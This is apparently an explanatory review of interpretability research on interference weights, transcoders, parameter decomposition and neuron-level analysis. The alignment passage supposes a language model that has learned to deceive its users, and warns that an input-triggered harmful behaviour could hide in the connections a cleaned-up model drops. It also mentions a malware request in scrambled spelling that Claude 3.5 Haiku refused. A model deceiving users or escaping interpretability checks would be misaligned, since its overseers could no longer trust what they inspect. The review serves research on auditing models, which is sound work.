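In the simplest toy model, real weights are mostly larger than interference weights, so a researcher could separate them by size. Language models are harder because the two kinds overlap. To imitate this, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated rule,

y = ReLU(Ax + v),

where A is a matrix of mostly zeros and v is a constant. They trained a network to follow this rule for 128 features while passing everything through 16 dimensions.

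In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated this model but kept the compressing matrix fixed during training. They then ranked the 16,384 virtual weights by several methods, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. With their own ranking, which they learned by gradient descent on the loss, the reduced network reached a lower loss than the complete one, as the theory of interference weights predicts.

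Because the researchers chose A themselves, they could also check which weights were real. Their learned ranking and two gradient-based rankings identified the real weights much better than the simple measures Olah and colleagues had tried, such as the size of a weight or how often its two features are active together. This supports the denoising interpretation better than a low loss alone does.

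But their method also sorted the interference weights by how much they helped, so the best-scoring version may have kept some that happened to be useful. The search was also powerful, since it learned 16,384 scores while the network had learned only 2,176 numbers. And deleting virtual weights removes the limit on rank, so some of the gain may come from a computation that would not fit through 16 dimensions.

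Arora and colleagues object to judging each weight by ablating it alone, because weights can have different effects in combination. In the five-feature example, a negative weight that cancels a false signal is useful only while that signal is present.

### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and an internal state of only 256 dimensions. They replaced its block of neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's errors so that the outputs stayed the same. Then they multiplied out the paths between tokens, positions in the text, features and output logits. The sizes below follow from the network's dimensions.

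| Virtual weights | Number, in millions |
| --- | --- |
| From tokens and positions to logits | 21.0 |
| From tokens and positions to features | 21.0 |
| From features to logits | 16.8 |
| From tokens and positions to logits, through attention | 83.9 |
| From tokens and positions to features, through attention | 83.9 |
| Between pairs of tokens or positions, setting attention | 104.9 |
| Total | about 331 |

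The expanded model gives each pair of endpoints its own weight, so it has more than 100 times as many weights as the original has parameters. Before pruning, it computes exactly the same function as the original.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the network completes correctly by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The prediction is the sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention and one from the neurons. The highest-scoring token in each is wrong ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly high in all three.

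The largest direct connection from "IN" to the logits raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes a prediction during training, it makes the prediction worse. A network that could set each virtual weight separately would not benefit from making this one large. It is the clearest interference weight in the study, and it connects two ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen transcoder feature cannot be responsible.

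### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here p is the list of output probabilities, a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and E is the average over the data. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. For a weight w that feeds a single logit j, the formula reduces to

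½w² E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activity of the weight's source.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in task loss from removing a weight, the same ΔL used for whole substitutes. A negative value means the model does better without the weight. Effectiveness measures how much fidelity, in the sense used for whole substitutes, is lost by removing it.

In an illustrative example, "IN" is always the current token, so s = 1. One weight from "IN" adds 2 to the logit of "utions", which has a probability of 0.00001. Another adds 0.5 to the logit of "E", which has a probability of 0.2 and is the correct next token 20 percent of the time.

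| Weight | Size | Effectiveness, in nats | Helpfulness, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "IN" to "utions" | 2 | 0.00002 | −0.000009 |
| "IN" to "E" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The weight to "utions" is four times as large but a thousand times less effective, because "utions" has almost no chance of being predicted anyway. In the real network, it is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

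The expansion of cross-entropy used earlier for whole substitutes shows how a weight can be harmful at all. For a weight that feeds one logit,

helpfulness = E[KL(p‖q)] + E[(tⱼ − pⱼ)sw],

where q is the output without the weight and tⱼ is 1 if token j is correct and 0 otherwise. The KL term is what effectiveness estimates, and it is never negative. A weight is therefore harmful only if the model misjudges the probability of token j in the direction the weight pushes it, and only if this error outweighs the KL term.

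If someone trained each virtual weight directly to its best value, the error term would average zero on the training data, and none of these weights could be harmful. In the real network, changing the connection from "IN" to "utions" also changes many others that share the same 256 dimensions, which can leave some weights harmful. Unfinished training can also leave harmful weights. This network's loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of them.

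### What pruning achieved

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens to see how helpfulness depends on effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were similarly effective. The most effective weights were all helpful. Within each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

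The size of a weight was a less reliable guide, though not always a bad one. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on characters and bytes that do occur in Chinese. But a feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list but left some harmful weights near the top. Another feature was active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest direct inputs came from positions in the text, but these were misleading because an opposite input through attention almost cancelled them.

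The researchers then pruned the network, starting with the least effective weights. The complete network's loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss, in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 55 percent | 0.0001 |
| 30 percent | 0.011 |
| 15 percent | 0.070 |

Pruning the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and pruning 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Pruning by size raised it much more. But even pruning by effectiveness raised the loss in every case, so it did not produce a model that outperforms the original. This is unsurprising, because effectiveness does not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. Removing the least effective weights preserves the model's outputs, including its mistakes.

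To improve the model by removing weights, one would have to choose them by how much they help. Calculating this takes little compute for weights that feed the logits directly but a lot for the rest, so the researchers measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6 percent helped on average, 12.7 percent had no effect, and about 40 percent raised the loss on average, although many of those effects were too close to zero to be sure.

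The sample gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Its helpful weights lowered the loss by 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats in total, and its harmful ones raised it by 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. Scaled up to 331 million weights, these totals become about 6.1 and 0.5 nats. Deleting every harmful weight would lower the loss from 3.38 to about 2.9 if the effects added up, but they probably don't, since the net benefit of 5.7 nats is more than the 4.9 nats by which the trained network beats a uniform guess. A few unusually strong weights in the sample could also distort the estimate. Nobody has yet tested it by deleting all the harmful weights.

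Even with most of its virtual weights removed, the substitute model would be hard to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 percent of the total help requires 2.43 percent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99 percent requires about 45 million. They suspect that the same computation would need fewer connections if they described it with better units than tokens and transcoder features.

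### Agreement between networks

If interference weights are accidents of training, they should differ between networks that start from different random weights, while real weights, which the task requires, should recur. Olah and colleagues trained their toy model twice to check this. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more orderly but still did not agree.

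This is good evidence for the denoising interpretation because it does not depend on the loss of a cleaned-up model. Turner and colleagues analysed only one trained network, but the same test would work on their example. If another network were trained from different random starting weights, the connection from "IN" to "E" should reappear and the one to "utions" should not.

The test works less well when features are correlated. In the toy model that Olah and colleagues trained twice, features were independent, so it did not matter which ones overlapped. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. The network gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", so the presence of one helped it reconstruct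 the other.

Suppose two features usually occur together, and a network gives both the same direction with a length of √0.5. Each feature then connects to itself and to the other with a weight of 0.5. When both are present, each output is 1, but without the connection between them it would be only 0.5. The connection exists because the features share a direction. Its ideal value would be 0 in a network with enough room to separate them, but deleting it makes this network worse.

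Turner and colleagues use the loss definition, which counts such a connection as real as long as it helps on average, so they would not discard it. Prieto and colleagues found that this kind of overlap was more common in networks with little space or with weight decay. Turner and colleagues trained without weight decay, so other language models may contain more useful interference than theirs.

Correlations in the data can also produce the same interference in independently trained networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, reports that attacks designed for one network worked on another more often when the two networks' features overlapped in similar ways. As correlations in the inputs made the overlaps more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 percent. Finding the same weight in several networks therefore doesn't prove that it is real, since interference caused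 by the data would also recur.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network get it wrong. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference between features is a major cause. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, and biases suppress the false signals between them. But an attacker can activate many interfering features a little, so that their false signals add up.

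Suppose 40 features each connect to a target feature with an interference weight of 0.1, and the target has a bias of −0.1. One fully active feature adds 0.1, which the bias cancels. An attacker who raises all 40 features by 0.05 adds 40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the target becomes active at 0.1 although it is absent from the input. A cleaned-up network without the 40 connections would correctly leave the target inactive, so anyone who used it to predict the original's behaviour would wrongly expect the attack to fail.

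Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also trained networks on adversarial examples, which made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

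The evidence from a realistic network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not show that it makes the classifier vulnerable, or how much it contributes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that much of the evidence from trained networks relies on indirect measures.

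Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its weak features, and that fewer features need less overlap. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This weakens the ResNet18 evidence, since a robust classifier might have less superposition simply because it has stopped using fragile features, even if interference had not caused its mistakes. The toy experiments in which Gorton and Lewis varied superposition do not depend on that evidence.

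If interference does cause adversarial examples, we could easily miss this if we looked only at effectiveness and helpfulness, because both are averages over ordinary text. A weight that matters only on an attacker's input can have almost no effect on either average, so it would be among the first weights pruned.

### Which goals allow researchers to ignore interference

Olah and colleagues accept that interference weights are actual connections in the model, and they mention a possible link to adversarial examples. They think whether researchers can ignore these weights depends on the goal. Their own priority is alignment, which concerns whether a model's aims and behaviour are what its developers intended. For this, they want to study mainly the real weights and include interference only where it is relevant. They think interference quite likely matters much less than real weights for alignment,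 but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

Whether a cleaned-up model still shows an alignment failure depends on what causes the failure. If a model has learned to deceive its users, the computation behind the deception presumably lowers the training loss in some contexts, so it should survive the removal of weights that only raise the loss. But if an unusual input can trigger harmful behaviour through accidental connections, a cleaned-up model may look safe because it lacks those connections.

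*Dmitry's Koan*, a forum post, agrees that no researcher wants to explain all of a network's noise, but it treats interpretations that don't allow for imprecision as suspect. For interference weights, allowing for imprecision would mean recording the deleted connections and testing on the original model whether they can combine to change its answers.

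## Learned replacement layers that match the outputs by another route

To look for interference weights, Turner and colleagues first replaced their network's neurons with a transcoder. Many researchers now study language models through such learned layers. These layers usually make the model slightly worse, so nobody mistakes them for a cleaned-up version of it. The danger is that a layer can closely match the original's outputs while computing them through different steps.

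### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using many more features than the MLP has neurons. Earlier sparse autoencoders only reconstruct a single list of activations, so they describe what the network represents at one point. Olah thinks researchers underrated the change from autoencoders to transcoders. Because a transcoder models a computation, it can produce the right output through a different computation from the one the MLP performs.

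*Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, uses a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If aᵏ lists the feature activities at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer 3 is

ŷ³ = W¹³a¹ + W²³a² + W³³a³,

where W¹³ holds the weights from layer-1 features to the layer-3 output, and so on. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions at all layers, plus a penalty on active features. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 percent.

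The *replacement model* uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP. Its errors accumulate because each layer receives the approximations of earlier layers instead of the activations used in training. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts.

The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The confidence limit excluded easy prompts. But because the original was right on every prompt, matching its answer was the same as being correct, so the test could not have detected a replacement model that corrected the original's mistakes.

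When studying a single prompt, the researchers make the match exact by recording the transcoder's error at every layer and position and adding it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the model's activations at their values on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output, but it would do so no matter how bad the transcoder was. If an MLP outputs 5, a transcoder that predicts 3 gets a correction of 2, and one that predicts 0 gets a correction of 5, so the total is 5 either way.

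The useful test is therefore to change something in both models and compare their responses. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the replacement model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The corrected model thus predicts the effects of a change reasonably well in nearby layers but poorly in distant ones.

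The corrections can also contain the part that needs explaining. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost everything the method found at the scrambled words was error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Freezing attention causes a similar problem. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The analysis showed information flowing from option B to the answer, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

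Meaningful-looking features don't prove much either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

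### A feature for a memorised data point

Olah built a very simple example of a transcoder that gets the mechanism wrong. The original network computes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two neurons for each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In most training inputs, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. But 5 percent of the inputs were the same list, p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else.

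Without the repeated list, the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. With it, the transcoder also learned a feature that is active on p and outputs p, and it changed the features for the first three numbers to be inactive on p. The original network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something the network had not.

The replacement layer memorised p because training penalised active features. The network's own method needs three active features to reproduce p, while the memorising feature does it alone. Memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training penalised active features. Such a feature would be faithful if the original network had also memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts.

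Suppose the memorising feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs if it is positive. On p, the sum is 3, so the feature correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1) but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder matches the network exactly on p but misrepresents which output depends on which input.

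Olah's remedy makes use of this difference. A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the network's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's table has ones in all nine places. Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables,

‖J(network) − J(transcoder)‖²,

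which is 6 in this example. The full table is too expensive to compute for a large layer, so training compares how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average.

The memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly off. Olah presents this as a preliminary result in a toy problem and warns that a transcoder might get around the penalty through features that have large weights but are barely active, because these change the Jacobian while adding little to the training loss. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small effects to the Jacobian that Olah regards as artefacts. Someone would then have to decide which small effects to ignore, as with interference weights.

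### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

Olah thought that replacing the model one step at a time gives a transcoder some protection against matching the outputs by another route. If two sorting programs must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection because, although they have to reproduce every layer's output, they can compute a late layer's output directly from an early layer's input.

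*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons,

ReLU(±(a − b) − 1) and ReLU(±(c − d) − 1), one for each sign,

and the second layer has one,

ReLU(sum of the four − 1).

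When a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1. The other two neurons do the same for the other pair of inputs. The sum reaches 2 only if the inputs differ within both pairs, so the last neuron outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, reproduced the outputs and found the second step. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected pairs that were equal. The transcoder thus replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer in the real network, but the transcoder's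 version has no such connection.

The usual penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. It grows with the combined length of the vectors a feature writes, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when one feature writes to extra layers than when new features activate there. Some transcoders limit only the number of active features, so writing to extra layers doesn't count toward the limit.

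The researchers suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer but have not tested it. A reader who tried something similar on the open model Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were distributed across layers.

Another reader asked for inputs where the transcoder's output clearly differs from the network's, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently.

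The reader's test is a good one, but it can be hard to find an input that exposes the difference. In the hand-built network, a sum of four single-step features,

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs,

gives exactly the network's final answer for all inputs between −1 and 1, not just the original 16. The two separate only outside that range. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network outputs 1 and the single-step version outputs 0. The trained transcoder may not have learned exactly these features, but they show that a circuit with a missing step can pass many tests on new inputs.

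Changing the first layer's outputs can change the network's answer but not the single-step version's, which reveals the difference between them. Matching outputs is a reasonable standard for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers, but not for someone who wants to edit the network or check whether it really carries out an intermediate step.

#### Evidence from language models

Cross-layer transcoders trained on real language models show signs of the same shortcut. On GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. On Gemma-2-2b, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers in a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread roughly evenly across all layers in per-layer transcoders.

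The two kinds of transcoder can also imply different explanations of the same behaviour. For example, Gemma-2-2b correctly predicts "sell" at the end of the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders' explanation combines general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words about selling, plus some memorisation. The cross-layer transcoder's explanation is almost pure memorisation.

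To check whether the verb features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the verb prompts and in none of the controls. Pushing the features in the opposite direction made the model under study write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features.

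This is good evidence that the model can use a general verb computation, but not that it relies on one to recite the MIT licence. Nobody knows the mechanism, and the researchers accept that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* mentions a similar trade-off. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The merged version is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

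### What the training rewards

Whether a learned substitute can outperform its original depends largely on what its training minimises.

| Training target | Lowest when | Effect of correcting the original's mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in reconstructing activations | The activations match the original's | Makes the score worse |
| KL divergence from the original's outputs | The output probabilities match the original's | Makes the score worse |
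| Task loss | The predictions match the data | Improves the score |

Of the three training targets, only task loss rewards a substitute for beating the original. A substitute trained on either of the others might still beat the original on some test, as the linear formulas beat Goldberg's clinicians, but only as a side effect of failing to match it.

Training replacement layers to match the original activations at every layer restricts how they compute the output as well as the output itself. But it also penalizes errors in activations that barely influence the output, and cross-layer transcoders can still skip steps. Training on KL divergence penalizes only differences in the output and doesn't restrict the intermediate computation, so the replaced layers can work together in ways that the original layers do not.

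*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) compared its own method, which the next part describes, with transcoders trained either layer by layer or on the model's final output. The transcoders tended to do well on the target they had trained on and less well on others. Those trained on the final output also had less coherent features. To test coherence, the paper had another language model pick out the one text in a set that did not activate the feature.

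Researchers can also keep the sparse layer fixed and adapt the language model around it, for example with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the existing weights. Suppose an MLP outputs 5, the sparse layer predicts 4, and the next layer doubles its input, giving 8 instead of 10. Training can restore the 10 by changing the factor from 2 to 2.5, but the sparse layer still predicts 4, and the next layer now differs from the original too. The output improves because the rest of the model has learned to compensate for the sparse layer's error. Training to minimise KL divergence from the original model keeps the outputs close to the original's, but if the training minimises task loss, the adapted model may also learn things the original hadn't. A circuit traced through it then explains the adapted model and may not explain the original.

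Adapting the model is very tempting because inserting sparse layers degrades its performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting just one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small.

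### Parts that sum to the original weights

Braun and colleagues' method, a form of *parameter decomposition*, adds no new layers. It splits each weight matrix into simple parts that each read one direction and write one pattern, like the components of a singular value decomposition. A remainder term covers whatever the parts miss, so the total exactly equals the original matrix. Unlike singular value decomposition, the method can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, because the network may carry out more computations than it has dimensions.

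Requiring the parts to add up to the original is not enough, since a whole matrix treated as a single part would pass. Training also favors parts that can be used sparingly, so that only a few are needed for any given input. Removing the others, completely or partly and in any combination, must leave the outputs close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. The method tests random combinations of removals and uses an adversarial search to find the most damaging ones.

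Testing different combinations of parts rules out the kind of memorisation Olah found. Suppose the method created a separate part for every training text, each giving exactly the model's output on that text. The result would be perfect with only the matching part switched on, but the adversary can also switch on parts that belong to other texts, which would ruin the output.

The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed the method up to 38,912 parts, but it used about 10,000, and each token needed 205 on average. Doubling or quadrupling the limit hardly changed the number used, whereas larger transcoders split their features into ever narrower ones.

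The original model's loss was 2.71 nats, and the parts without the remainder reached 2.72. The difference is small, but the original had reached 2.72 after only about 82 percent of its training. Randomly and partially removing the supposedly unnecessary parts gave a loss of 2.84, which the original had reached after 27 percent of its training.

The decomposition still fails against the adversary. Its outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the adversary's search and by 40 nats after 320 steps, so some parts that the method labels unnecessary matter in combination. But Braun and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine harmless interference from unused parts until it changes the output. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

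#### A six-part circuit that beats the model

A substitute built from the model's own weights can still outperform the original if its parts are selected by task loss. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the parts behind this prediction, the researchers minimised both the task loss on "her" and the number of parts kept, first without the adversary and then with it.

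| Version | Probability of "her" | Probability under the adversary's worst removals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete model | 0.586 | – |
| 6 parts, chosen without the adversary | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts, chosen with the adversary | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret. Some carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and others make a pronoun more likely after "lost". They lower the task loss on "her" from 0.53 to 0.11 nats, which might suggest that the rest of the model was only interfering with the prediction.

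The adversary's result contradicts this. If parts outside the six are switched on in the wrong combination, the prediction collapses. In the complete model, other parts that the six-part circuit leaves out must limit those signals. The circuit's outputs also diverge from the model's by at least 0.32 nats. Minimising KL divergence would have moved the probability towards 0.586, but the search used task loss, which keeps falling as the probability rises.

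Braun and colleagues say that small circuits like this often score much better than the model, and take this as further evidence that the circuits are unfaithful. But the 150-part circuit overshoots the model's score even further, reaching 1.000, so the overshoot comes from the training target and, unlike the adversary, does not distinguish the better circuit from the worse one.

In a second example, the model closes an angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. The researchers found a circuit of 158 parts with the adversary's help. When they removed the circuit's layer-1 attention outputs from the complete model, the probability fell to 0.015. But when they removed the same outputs from the circuit and ran the rest on its own, the probability stayed at about 1.000. Anyone who tested only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need those outputs.

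### Attention heads replaced by Python programs

A program is easier to read than a list of weights, and researchers can run it inside the network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the head,

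overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is the head's attention to each word and Â is the program's. If a head divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two words and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54.

They then replaced the heads' attention patterns in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average, or about 0.15 nats of loss. On six question-answering tests, accuracy did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads.

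These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the programs capture what the heads do. Hayes and colleagues also deleted the same heads in the same order, a control like Dawes's random weights. On the question-answering tests, deletion did about as well as the programs until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, the perplexities were also indistinguishable for about the first quarter of the heads. Many of the first heads removed attend mostly to the first word and contribute little, so replacing them with a good program is no better than deleting them.

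The evidence for the programs comes from the heads replaced later, where the programs clearly do better than deletion. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs also gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested. As another control, Hayes and colleagues used programs of the wrong type, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads. This shows that a bad attention pattern does harm, but the control is easy to beat because deleting the heads does much less harm.

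Some models answered questions slightly better after the first few replacements of heads with programs. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the effect of pruning. If so, the gain comes from removing the head, and any other program that did as little in its place would have produced the same gain.

The programs also leave much of each head unexplained. A program works from the raw text, sometimes with a grammar parser, while the head works from the model's internal state, so the two cannot follow the same steps. The program determines only where the head attends, and the network's own weights still determine what the head copies from there. The best program for a head was usually written for a different head, in 95.8 percent of cases for GPT-2. That is useful if many heads share a few general patterns, but it means a good match isn't specific to one head.

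### Studying the network's own neurons

The simplest way to avoid an unfaithful substitute is to study the original model directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had turned to second models too quickly. They had done so because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated features together. If that is right, training a second model may be the only way to separate them.

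Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, reexamined the evidence that features spread across unrelated neurons. The best-known example was a car feature in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that appeared to spread across dog neurons. Cammarata found that circuit with Olah in 2019, but now says that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network was not storing the car feature there. At the time, almost no neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret.

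Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

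In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

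Further support comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), who looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks the unrelated question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

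Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws on the parameter decomposition by Braun and colleagues. The model they decomposed has 12,288 MLP neurons, but the decomposition uses fewer than 10,000 parts for the MLPs and attention together. If the MLPs performed more computations than they have neurons, the method should have needed more parts. It may have missed rare computations, though, since its parts do not fully reproduce the model. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the state that passes between layers.

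The main reply so far is about how many neurons one would have to study. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model and leave out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8 percent.

inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

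| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 → 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 → 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 → 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 → 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the number rose about 20-fold. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, and these figures do not refute it. But a network of readable neurons can still be very hard to follow if each prediction depends on hundreds of thousands of them.

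Part of the apparent cleanness may also come from how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. In two such models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the model sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

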